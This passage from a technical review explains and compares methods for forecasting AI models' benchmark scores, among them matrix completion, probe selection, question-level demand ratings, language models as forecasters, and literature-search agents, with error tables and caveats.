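Here $\bar x$ is the average of all the known values, $\bar x_m$ is the average for the model, and $\bar x_b$ is the average for the benchmark. The two differences are the model offset and the benchmark offset. The last two terms are the correction, which has rank 2 because it uses two numbers per model ($u$) and two per benchmark ($v$). Standardising has set every column's average to zero, so $\bar x$ and $\bar x_b$ are both zero, and the estimate is the model's average plus the correction. Step 4 restores the benchmark's original average.

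Suppose a new model has taken only a coding test and a web-search test. It scored 1.2 standard deviations above average on the first and 0.4 above average on the second, so its offset is 0.8. Measured from that offset, it did 0.4 better than expected at coding and 0.4 worse at web search. To keep the arithmetic short, use one pair of numbers instead of two, with $v=1$ for the coding test, $v=-1$ for the web-search test and $v=-0.5$ for the maths test to be forecast. The best $u$ for this model is

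$$u = \frac{(1)(0.4)+(-1)(-0.4)}{1^2+(-1)^2+0.1} = 0.38$$

The correction for maths is $0.38\times(-0.5)$, or about −0.2, which reduces the estimate from 0.8 to 0.6. If the maths column has an average logit of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0, the forecast logit is $0.4+0.6\times1.0=1.0$, which the logistic function converts to 73%. Without the correction, the forecast would have been 77%.

The 0.1 in the denominator is a penalty that shrinks the corrections towards zero, and it has the most effect when a model has few scores. A model with a single score gets no correction, because its average is that score and the two don't differ. BenchPress then predicts that the model is equally far above or below average on every benchmark.

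In a real matrix, both the $u$ values and the $v$ values are unknown. Alternating least squares starts with random values for one set and finds the best values for the other. It then holds those fixed, improves the first set, and repeats. Each half of the cycle is an ordinary regression with an exact solution. The result can depend on the random start, so BenchPress averages ten runs.

Using plain averages can underestimate strong models. If only the strongest models have taken a benchmark, a very strong model may score close to the average on it. A model with most of its scores on such benchmarks would get too low an offset, and its forecasts on older, easier tests would be too low unless the correction made up the difference.

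### Accuracy compared with other methods

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested twelve methods with seven ways of transforming the scores. They hid half of each model's known scores, forecast them from everything else, and repeated this with 30 different splits. The table shows results for some of the methods, using the logit transform except for nearest benchmarks, which used ranks:

| Method | Median absolute error (points) | Hidden scores it could forecast |
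|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 10.04 | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 8.16 | 100% |
| Nearest benchmarks | 6.29 | 100% |
| Soft-Impute | 5.10 | 100% |
| Regression on similar models | 4.69 | 72% |
| Regression on correlated benchmarks | 4.69 | 79% |
| BenchPress | 4.63 | 100% |

The nearest-benchmarks method averages the model's available standardised scores on the ten benchmarks that correlate most strongly with the target. Regression on correlated benchmarks fits a separate line to predict the target from each of up to seven benchmarks, then averages the predictions, giving more weight to the lines that fit better. This method leaves a cell blank if the model has no score on a suitable benchmark, or if too few models have scores on both the benchmark and the target to fit a line.

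Regression therefore looks slightly better in the table than it should. It leaves blank the cells with the least evidence, which are probably also the hardest to predict, and these don't count towards its error. BenchPress has to predict them all. Regression would still serve almost as well for someone who needs only a few scores on popular benchmarks, and a line through one pair of benchmarks is easier to inspect.

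Probabilistic matrix factorisation uses essentially the same formula as BenchPress without the offsets, and its error was much larger. Soft-Impute also has no separate offsets, but its error was only half a point larger than that of BenchPress, so the way a method fits its factors must matter as well. Soft-Impute fills the gaps with a first guess, finds the best two-factor approximation of the whole table, puts the known scores back and repeats.

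A median error of 4.63 points is small enough to show roughly where a model stands, but not to choose between two models a couple of points apart. (BenchPress also estimates how reliable each forecast is.)

The method did about as well on newer data. On the larger August 2026 version of the matrix, its median error was 4.43 points, the lowest of all the configurations tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also built matrices from HELM and from Every Eval Ever, a community collection of evaluation results:

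| Matrix | Models × benchmarks | BenchPress | Median score of each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 83 × 207 | 2.87 | 4.12 |
| Every Eval Ever | 653 × 498 | 2.89 | 7.00 |

The method's errors are nearly equal on Every Eval Ever and HELM, but it reduced the error of a simple guess by 59% on Every Eval Ever and by only 30% on HELM. Scores within a HELM benchmark are close together, so a guess made without knowing anything about the model would typically be off by only about four points.

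### Choosing which benchmarks to run

A developer with a new model and a small budget can choose which scores to measure. Zeng and Papailiopoulos looked for the benchmarks that best predict the rest. They first tried each benchmark alone and kept the one that gave the lowest prediction error. They then tried adding each of the others to it, again keeping the best, and continued until they had ten. They ran this search once over all 133 benchmarks and once over 25 that are cheap to run.

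| Candidates | First five probes | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces rating, MMLU-Pro, ARC-AGI-1 | 3.93 |
| Cheap benchmarks | GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, MATH-500, AIME 2026 | 4.55 |

Both lists include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Most of the other benchmarks test mathematics, programming or abstract puzzles. Random sets of the same size did much worse.

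Adding one probe at a time can miss a good combination, so they also tested all 53,130 sets of five benchmarks that take little compute. The best set had an error of 4.47 points, only 0.08 lower than the set built one probe at a time, and the two sets shared three probes. Several sets apparently work about equally well, so a developer who already has scores on similar benchmarks has little reason to run these exact ones.

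The errors of 3.93 and 4.55 points probably underestimate the error for a new model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the probes using the same matrix they used to measure the error, so the choice partly fits the peculiarities of those 84 models. They recommend the sets for that version of the matrix and advise repeating the search on any other. A stricter test would choose the probes using older models and measure the error on newer ones.

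They also count each measured probe score as a forecast with zero error. Five probes for 84 models make up at most 420 of the 2,604 known scores, or 16%. If all 420 existed, only 40% of the actual forecasts would have errors below the reported median, instead of 50%. Missing probe scores have the opposite effect and raise the reported error. When a model had no published score on a probe, BenchPress made its forecasts without that score, whereas a developer could run all five probes. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* has the same limitation in its test on this matrix, because a model may lack scores on some of the chosen benchmarks.

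A fixed list of tests also makes no use of early results when choosing later tests. In *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose each new test according to how uncertain its result was. They ran 108 models that accept both images and text on 176 datasets, then hid some of the scores. Their version of probabilistic matrix factorisation produces a hundred plausible values for each missing score instead of one. If those values are far apart, the score is uncertain and the test is worth running. When 20% of the scores were visible at the start, choosing tests this way improved the remaining predictions faster than choosing them at random, especially over the first few rounds.

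Another way to save money is to run a small sample of the target benchmark's questions. Zhao and colleagues compared this with forecasting from other scores, with 80% of the table visible. For datasets scored by accuracy, the root mean squared error was 7.4 points for forecasting, 15.2 for running a random tenth of the questions, and 6.9 for the two combined. A sample of about ten questions should give an error of about 15 points, so many of these samples must have been tiny. A tenth of a benchmark with 5,000 questions would give a far more precise estimate than any forecast from other benchmarks.

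Answers to individual questions could also improve the forecasts by distinguishing between models with the same overall score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) criticises BenchPress, observational scaling laws and similar methods for using only overall scores, since two models that both score 60% may have solved quite different questions. But developers often publish only the overall score, especially for the newest models.

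### Forecasts for newly released models

In the main test, BenchPress could use models released after the one it was forecasting. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed this advantage in their test on 27 new releases, from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November. For each one, they fitted the method only to the 23 to 59 models released earlier. With one, five and ten known scores, chosen at random, the median errors were the 9.20, 4.83 and 2.57 points given earlier.

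The error with one known score is only a little below the 10.04 points for benchmark averages in the main test, although the two tests cover different models. Five scores cut it by almost half. The further improvement with ten is mostly an illusion, because some of the models have few scores besides the ten that count as zero errors. The results for individual models make this clear:

| Model | Scores in the matrix | Error with 1 known | With 5 known | With 10 known |
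|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

With ten scores revealed, Grok 3 Beta has ten errors of zero for those scores and eleven errors from actual predictions. The median of 21 values is the eleventh smallest, so the model's median error of 0.5 is the error of its best prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have enough scores that the zeros matter much less, so their errors of 4 to 6 points are a more realistic guide to how accurate predictions from ten known scores can be.

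Two other choices make the test easier than a real forecast. Each of the 27 models has more than 20 published scores, so obscure models are missing. The date limit applies to models, not individual scores, so the fitting data could include an older model's results published after the new model came out.

### Putting models in the right order

People often want to know which of two models is better at a task, and forecasts can rank them correctly even if both scores are wrong. Zeng and Papailiopoulos ranked the models on each benchmark, using forecasts for the hidden scores, then checked every pair in which at least one score was a forecast. BenchPress ordered 83.8% of these pairs correctly, and 92.1% of those whose actual scores differed by at least five points.

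Many of these pairs are easy to order because one model is much stronger at almost everything. When the researchers chose probes specifically for ranking, GPQA Diamond alone correctly ordered 78.9% of the pairs that differed by at least five points, and ten probes raised this to 88.9%.

Picking out the best models is harder. The predicted top tenth of a benchmark's ranking typically contained 72.4% of the models that belonged there, even though about half of the scores in the ranking were measured rather than predicted. Leading models released in the same season often score within five points of each other, so a buyer choosing among them should run the benchmark.

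### A language model as the forecaster

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the same hidden scores. For each one, the prompt contained the target model's known scores and the results of five other models. Of the models that had scores on the target benchmark, these were the five whose scores correlated most strongly with the target model's. They asked GPT-5.5 for a quick estimate without any written calculation.

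| Forecaster | Names of models and benchmarks | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Shown | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 |

GPT-5.5 was about as accurate as BenchPress when labels such as "Benchmark A" replaced the names. Five well-chosen comparisons apparently contain most of the useful information in the matrix. BenchPress is still far cheaper because it fills every cell in one fit, while the language model needs a paid request for every score or batch of scores.

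Giving GPT-5.5 the names reduced its error by 1.2 points. It may have used general knowledge, for example that AIME is a maths contest and that a certain developer's models tend to be good at maths. Or it may have memorised some of the scores, because the matrix consists of public results, many of them published long before GPT-5.5 was released. Only general knowledge would help with new models, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations, so the 3.50-point error may be too optimistic for the cases in which people need a forecast. Repeating the test with models released after GPT-5.5's training cutoff would settle most of the question.

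### Matrix completion or an observational scaling law?

Few models in a public matrix of scores have results on all the same probe benchmarks, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos had to fill in missing scores to compare an observational scaling law with BenchPress. In one version, they used the eight benchmarks with the most scores as probes and estimated the missing values. In another, they filled in the entire matrix first. The first version had a median error of 5.94 points and the second 12.17, compared with 4.63 for BenchPress.

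They suggest that BenchPress did better partly because it uses every score a model has. If a model has 30 scores and only six are on the probe benchmarks, an observational scaling law doesn't use the other 24. The scaling law approach also fits a separate curve for each target benchmark, which is difficult when few models have scores on it. BenchPress estimates the model's two $u$ values from all of its scores, so the rest of the matrix helps predict scores on a benchmark with few results.

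However, the test suited BenchPress, because hiding scores at random leaves many results from equally strong models in the fitting data. The observational scaling law was designed for cases where there are none. Zeng and Papailiopoulos consider it the better choice for forecasting a stronger model from weaker ones, but they base this on how the methods work and did not compare them in that situation. Matrix completion is a sensible choice when the matrix has many gaps and contains models of similar strength. An observational scaling law makes more sense when the new model is stronger than all the others and the forecaster can run the same probes on every model.

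### When a model has almost no scores

Matrix completion can be less accurate than simple averages when very few scores are known. Zhao and colleagues found that their factorisation was more accurate than averages when more than 10% of the table was visible, but could be worse below that. When they added seven new models and half of each one's scores were known, the factorisation's error was 15% lower than that of a simple combination of averages. With only 20% known, it was 8% higher.

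To improve forecasts when few scores are known, Zhao and colleagues added each model's size, its family and the component it uses to process images. With these additions and a more flexible statistical model, the forecasts were slightly better than the averages even with 20% of the scores known. Facts about the models improved the forecasts considerably, but descriptions of the datasets helped very little.

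Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Performance Prediction for Large Language Models*, measured how much such facts add for text models. Their matrix has 72 models and 29 tasks, with 56% of the cells filled. The average absolute error was 9.5 points for matrix factorisation and 8.9 for a neural network that learns how the numbers for a model and a task combine. Giving the network facts about both reduced the error to 7.9. (These are averages, so they aren't comparable with the medians for BenchPress.)

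The network reached 8.6 points from the facts alone, without the identity of the model or task as input. But the facts include the model's family, and the hidden scores came from across the matrix, so the training data usually included results from the same family on the same task. This makes the result weaker evidence than it seems that scores can be forecast from a specification sheet.

In a second experiment, which is more relevant to new models, Zhang and colleagues forecast the scores of large models such as Llama-2 70B, first with none of the model's scores and then with two. Their method was more accurate than an ordinary scaling law when it had two scores. With none, the scaling law had the lower squared error, although it achieved this by predicting close to 50% for most tasks. The paper's general claim to surpass scaling laws therefore doesn't hold for a model that nobody has tested.

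Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, used documents instead of a fixed list of facts. Their method works in three stages:

1. It collects technical reports, model descriptions and online comments from the first days after a model's release, and removes any benchmark scores from them.
2. It converts the text into numbers and adds these to a probabilistic matrix factorisation, which makes a first forecast.
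3. A language model compares that forecast with the scores of related models and of models with similar results. It then proposes an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1. The final forecast is the first one plus the adjustment multiplied by the confidence.

In one case, the first forecast for InternVL3-78B on a general image-understanding test was 95.65. An earlier model from the same family had scored 88.4, and others of similar size had scored between 86.8 and 88.2. The language model lowered the forecast to 88.65, within 0.15 points of the actual score.

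The main test used 285 vision-language models and 28 benchmarks. Wang and colleagues kept all the scores of the 194 models released before January 2025 and hid 95% of the scores of the 91 newer ones, which left each newer model with an average of 1.4 known scores.

| Method | Average absolute error (points) |
|---|---|
| Language model with a description of the benchmark | 16.55 |
| Principal components | 11.82 |
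| Combination of averages | 9.74 |
| Language model with retrieved documents | 9.25 |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation | 8.18 |
| Factorisation with retrieved documents | 6.47 |
| Full method | 5.69 |

The language model was GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024 and so could not have included the newer models' scores. On its own it was less accurate than factorisation, even with the documents, and it was more useful for correcting a statistical forecast than for making one from scratch. Its lower accuracy on its own makes it more plausible that memorisation helped GPT-5.5 when it was given the names, though the two tests differ in too many ways to prove it.

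According to the table, the documents reduced the error by 1.7 points and the language model's adjustment reduced it by another 0.8. A separate breakdown in the same paper gives plain factorisation a much better result, which would make the adjustment more important than the documents, so it is unclear which contributed more. The 28 benchmarks also include English and Chinese versions of one test, each in an older and a newer edition. A known score on one makes the other three much easier to predict, so 1.4 known scores may be less useful in a more varied matrix.

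Adding the documents made factorisation slightly less accurate when Wang and colleagues held out models with new architectures and gave the method none of their scores. They think the factorisation had learned from descriptions of conventional models and so misjudged models that use only part of the network for each word. The language model's adjustment more than made up for this loss, but the whole method was only 0.6 points better than plain factorisation on their combined measure of error.

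## Forecasting scores on a benchmark no model has taken

No model has taken Contract law in the invented score matrix. For a benchmark like this, BenchPress has no scores to compute a column average or $v$ values from, the model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index cannot estimate a difficulty or slope, and an observational scaling law has no data to fit its curve to.

To forecast scores on a benchmark no model has taken, researchers have tried rating what each question demands, giving a language model a written description of the benchmark, and searching published papers for related results.

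### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe each question by how much it requires of various abilities and kinds of knowledge. The revised version that Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature* under the same title has the same main results, and adds tests with other raters and other lists of abilities. The method uses 18 scales, each with its own rubric (written instructions for assigning a level):

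| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | Attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; everyday knowledge; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
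| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5+, and each level of each rubric has three example questions. In a well-known psychology problem, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Length has its own scale, called volume, because ten easy additions that all have to be right are harder than one but need the same level of quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75 for a question with four options.

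The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 100 should be able to answer a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Zhou and colleagues based these figures loosely on education statistics and left a proper calibration to later work.

They used GPT-4o to apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, rating one question on one scale at a time. This required 289,944 ratings. Human raters took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so they would have needed at least 2,900 hours to do them all. A question's demand profile is its 18 levels, and a benchmark's demand profile shows how often each level occurs among its questions.

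To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 900 questions, with three people on each, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is perfect and random ratings score about 0. Values above 0.7 usually count as good, but by the index's standard formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83. An average of 0.86 could therefore mean that GPT-4o was one level off on most questions, or two levels off on a fifth of them.

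The choice of rater doesn't seem critical as long as it is a strong model. Agreement was 0.83 with DeepSeek-V3, and the forecasts were about as good. With the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B, agreement fell to 0.74 and the forecasts were moderately worse.

### Comparing demands with abilities

Zhou and colleagues also ran 15 language models on the rated questions and estimated each model's ability on the same scales. For each scale, they used only the questions on which no other demand was higher, because a model might fail the others for a different reason. They then fitted a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success.

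For Llama-3.1-405B and knowledge of natural sciences, this left 3,785 questions, and the ability was 4.3. The model answered 62% correctly. Repeating the level 5 questions many times would lower that to below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change. Adding other models to the data doesn't change the ability either, though it can change a model's Epoch Capabilities Index, as *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out.

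Zhou and colleagues illustrate the comparison with four unnamed scales. A model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2), and a question has demands (0, 4, 1, 0):

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 | Scale 3 | Scale 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ability minus demand | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |

The forecast is failure, because the model's second ability is two levels too low and its large surplus on the third scale doesn't make up for this. A method that reduced everything to one number would probably predict success, since the abilities average 2.25 and the demands only 1.25. Raising the second ability to 5 or lowering the second demand to 1 would make success likely.

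The *Nature* version replaces this example with a real model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, which has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K, the school maths test, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model scored 90.5%. On the hard half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, the demands are around 4 and sometimes 5, and it scored 13.3%. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy half of OlymMATH, but the model did slightly worse on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because GPQA also requires a lot of scientific knowledge. These scores were already known, so the example shows only that the profiles can explain results after the fact.

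### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar questions

For their forecasts, Zhou and colleagues replaced this simple comparison with a random forest, which averages the outputs of a collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts questions by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the logical demand is at least 4. The forest uses a question's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that a particular model will answer correctly. Each of the 15 models has a separate forest, trained on that model's successes and failures. The method therefore requires a record of which questions a model got right, so published benchmark scores aren't enough.

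They compared the demand-based forest with two predictors that use the question's wording instead of ratings. One is also a random forest, but its input is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the words. The other is LLaMA-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success directly from the text. Training took 4 seconds per model for the demand-based forest, not counting the ratings, and 300 hours on a GPU for the fine-tuned model.

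Discrimination is the chance that a question the model solved got a higher forecast than a question it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probability and the share of questions the model solved, taken over ten bands of probability and weighted by the number of questions in each. For example, if a predictor gives 100 questions a probability of about 70% and the model solves 60 of them, the gap for that band is about 0.10.

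The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones. Each cell shows discrimination first, then calibration error.

| Hidden questions | Demand levels | Embeddings | Fine-tuned LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

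On familiar tasks, the demand levels discriminated no better than the fine-tuned model, though they were better calibrated. Their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. The embedding predictor was slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks, presumably because the words associated with easy questions in the training data were not associated with easy questions there.

Demand levels work less well for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, than the overall average suggests. On new benchmarks, discrimination for the six reasoning models averaged 0.70 with demand levels, barely above the 0.68 with the fine-tuned LLaMA. For the other nine models, the figures were 0.77 and 0.69. Demand levels kept a clearer advantage in calibration, with an average error of 0.03 for the reasoning models, compared with 0.12 for the fine-tuned LLaMA. Zhou and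 colleagues attribute the weaker discrimination to a shortage of questions hard enough for the strongest models. Since most leading models now reason in this way, 0.70 is probably more relevant than the overall average.

The data are also cleaner than a real benchmark would be. Zhou and colleagues removed 27% of their initial 21,996 questions, mostly because GPT-4o judged them ambiguous, subjective or wrongly marked, or because two language models disagreed about whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Removing these questions makes sense for studying the method, but someone forecasting scores on a new benchmark has to account for its flawed questions too.

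### From question forecasts to a benchmark score

The forecast score for a benchmark is the average of the forecast probabilities that the model will answer each question correctly. Suppose Contract law has 200 questions. For the invented model Kestrel, the predictor assigns a probability of 0.9 to 100 questions, 0.6 to 60 and 0.2 to 40. The expected number of correct answers is 90 + 36 + 8 = 134, so the forecast is 67%.

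The accuracy of this average depends only on calibration. A predictor that gave every question a probability of 0.67 would produce the same forecast, even though it would not separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. A predictor that ranked the questions perfectly but set every probability 0.1 too high would overestimate the score by 10 percentage points.

As with averages over several tasks, errors that share a cause don't cancel. Let $v$ be the average squared error of a single question's forecast, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let $\rho$ be the average correlation between the errors on two different questions. If the errors average zero over many possible benchmarks, the typical error of the forecast score for $n$ questions is

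$$\sqrt{v\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)}$$

For the 200 contract questions, $v$ is 0.149 if the probabilities are right. If the errors are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the typical error is 2.7 points. A correlation of only 0.04 raises it to 8.2 points. With 2,000 questions, the typical error would fall to 0.9 points if the errors were independent, but only to 7.8 points with a correlation of 0.04.

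Forecast errors are likely to be correlated within a benchmark because its questions may all use the same unusual answer format or strict grader, or require a skill that none of the scales measures. If Kestrel is bad at reading cross-references between clauses, it will do worse than forecast on most of the contract questions, and adding more of them won't average out the error. Running one similar model on the benchmark would reveal much of the shared error, but then it would no longer be a benchmark that no model has taken.

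Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested predictors for individual questions, though they mention in their supplement that ability profiles could be used to forecast a benchmark's accuracy. The calibration error of 0.037 on new benchmarks doesn't mean forecasts of a whole benchmark's accuracy are off by 3.7 points. If the calculation combines questions from several benchmarks, forecasts that are too high on one can cancel forecasts that are too low on another.

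### How far rated demands transfer

The small drop in accuracy on new benchmarks is evidence that the ratings capture something general. If the predictor had only learned the quirks of particular tests, it would have done as badly as the embeddings. The scales also predicted better than two alternatives, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to classify learning goals.

However, the hidden benchmarks weren't very different from the rest. All 20 benchmarks came from nine papers and met the same selection rules, which required text-only questions with short answers that a language model could mark. *ADeLe v1.0* lists six of them as part of TimeBench, a collection of tests about dates and the order of events. Unless all six were hidden together, the predictor could learn from some of them before forecasting the others.

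GPT-4o rated the questions, helped to mark the answers, and was one of the 15 models whose success the ratings were meant to predict. If it gives high ratings to questions it finds hard, its ratings partly reveal its own results. This overlap doesn't seem to explain much of the accuracy. GPT-4o was the easiest model to predict on familiar tasks, but this was also true for the two predictors that didn't use its ratings. On new benchmarks, discrimination was nearly as high for Llama-3.1-405B (0.82) as for GPT-4o (0.83). A rater may still misjudge questions that are too hard for it, and these are the questions that matter most when forecasting a stronger model.

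The scales measure only the abilities that were included when they were designed. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the scales leave out navigation, images and robotics, and that any such list reflects the culture of the people who wrote it. They plan to add more. Until then, a question that depends on a missing ability gets low ratings and looks easy, and the forecast shows no sign of the omission.

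Even some of the listed abilities have had little testing. Only about 300 questions required any real modelling of other minds, and few required much spatial reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also report in their preprint that six of the scales predict success about as well as all 18. The other twelve may be redundant, or the 20 benchmarks may contain too few questions that depend on the abilities they measure. In the second case, nobody knows how well the method would forecast a benchmark that depends on those abilities.

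The method also gives everything at level 5 or above the same rating, so a very hard exam question and an unsolved research problem could have identical profiles. Few questions in the data reach that level. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, had some estimated abilities above 5, where the curve is an extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10+, but until someone builds it, the method can't distinguish between benchmarks designed to be hard for the latest models.

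### Forecasting from a written description

A benchmark's questions must exist before they can be rated, but a researcher can describe the benchmark while still deciding what to build. Park and colleagues tested whether language models can forecast scores from descriptions alone, using 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

They made the descriptions from finished papers:

1. GPT-5-mini read the paper that reported the result and the paper that introduced the dataset.
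2. It described the task, how the data were collected, the scoring rule, the prompt and anything that affects difficulty, such as the number of answer options.
3. It removed the dataset's name, all results and any summary statistics.

People then checked 60 of the descriptions against the original papers. None contained the score, and only one failed the check for identifying names. The descriptions lost some useful detail and were rated 3.9 out of 5 on average for preserving it.

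The score could also subtly affect how a description is worded. A paper may contain dozens of results, so the researchers gave GPT-5-mini the actual score to help it find the right one. It therefore had GPT-4o's score, whether 6% or 65%, when it chose which difficulties to mention. The check would have caught a number but not slightly more pessimistic wording. Having someone write the descriptions without seeing the scores would remove this doubt.

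GPT-5 made the best forecasts. Its average absolute error was 14.7 points on results from 2023 and 2024, compared with 21.4 for always guessing the average score. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, had an error of 19.6 points. Finding similar descriptions and averaging their scores gave an error of 19.9 points, so a forecaster apparently has to reason about the task as well as recognise its topic. Seven doctoral students who made 20 forecasts each were off by 19.6 points on average.

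Forecasts with an error of 15 points are too imprecise to predict how a model will rank among its competitors, but they may still distinguish an easy benchmark from a hard one. In one example, Park and colleagues described two sets of word puzzles from a radio show. Callers solve the first kind live in a few seconds, and listeners have a week to solve the second. GPT-5 forecast that GPT-4o would score 68% on the first set and 14% on the second, and it scored 65% and 6%. More generally, GPT-5 was much better than chance at ordering two subsets of the same dataset by difficulty, and almost 20 percentage points better than Qwen3-32B.

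Park and colleagues examined GPT-5's 100 largest forecasting errors on tasks scored by accuracy. In 34 of them, the forecast was too close to the score expected from guessing. In another 32, it underestimated how errors build up over several steps. A model that gets each of ten independent steps right 95% of the time will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. In 22 cases, the forecast relied on a model's general ability, which didn't carry over to the task.

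### Searching, confidence and recent results

A forecaster with access to a search engine might find the answer instead of predicting it. When Park and colleagues let GPT-5 use its built-in web search, about 70% of the source papers became identifiable. They replaced the built-in search with their own tool, which covered the preprint site arXiv and blocked the two papers behind each result. GPT-5 could search up to four times and received at most two documents each time. Using this tool reduced GPT-5's error only from 14.7 to 14.0 points and made Qwen3-32B slightly worse.

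GPT-5 could also have memorized results during training. To check, Park and colleagues tested it on 1,523 results from papers published in 2025, after its training data ended. The error was 14.8 points, almost the same as for the older papers. Among the 2025 results, the error was 15.1 points for datasets introduced in the same paper as the result and 14.7 for datasets from earlier papers. If GPT-5 had relied heavily on memorized scores, its error should have been clearly lower for the older papers and datasets.

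A stricter test used 79 results from 52 newly released papers, with the forecasts made before search engines had indexed the papers. When GPT-5 used its normal web search, any forecast for which it found the paper itself was discarded. The error was 15.0 points without search and 14.1 with it, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average.

Park and colleagues also asked for a confidence level with each forecast. In the 23 cases where GPT-5 with search was more than 50% confident, the average error was 9.3 points, which implies about 16 points for the other 56. Its confidence therefore helps in deciding which forecasts to trust, although the sample is small and those 23 cases may have been easier. Error fell faster with rising confidence for the older results than for the 2025 results. They suggest that GPT-5 may have been most confident about material it had seen during training.

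All of these results concern GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two widely studied models. A forecaster that has read hundreds of papers about a model has a good idea of what it can do. For a new model, the forecaster would have to rely on the model's scores on other benchmarks, and Park and colleagues did not test forecasts made that way.

### Forecasting from published results on related tasks

A benchmark may lack scores in the form someone needs, even though papers report similar results. This often happens with languages. A developer may want to know how well a model translates Nepali when the published results cover only Hindi, or only other models.

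*LITMUS (RE)AGENT* (Mittal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system for this problem and 1,500 questions to test it on. Half of the questions ask for a score, and half ask which model or language does best. The questions cover programming, mathematics, question answering, text classification, summarisation and translation. To make some results unavailable, the researchers removed papers from the collection that supplied the correct answers and let the system search only the rest.

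The system, based on GPT-4.1, breaks each question into several hypotheses, such as that performance in Nepali will resemble performance in Hindi. A separate group of agents investigates each hypothesis by searching the papers, consulting notes on how experts analyse such problems, and writing code that fits a regression using measured similarities between languages. A final agent combines their findings into a forecast with citations.

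The table shows the average absolute error, in points, for different kinds of evidence. GPT-4.1 alone received the same restricted evidence in a single prompt.

| Evidence in the searchable papers | Full system | GPT-4.1 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Target language and target model family | 9.4 | 14.5 |
| Target language, other model families | 10.3 | 16.0 |
| A similar language, target model family | 9.0 | 15.4 |
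| Only distant languages, target model family | 11.7 | 19.1 |
| Other languages and other model families | 11.9 | 17.7 |

The first row mainly tests searching and reading, because the papers can contain the answer itself. The other four rows are real forecasts, and their errors average 10.7 points for the full system and 17.1 for GPT-4.1 alone. Surprisingly, the system did no better with direct evidence than with evidence from a similar language. Mittal and colleagues suggest that direct evidence can be noisy. Two papers may report different scores for the same model, task and language because the test conditions differed, which limits how accurate any forecast from the literature can be.

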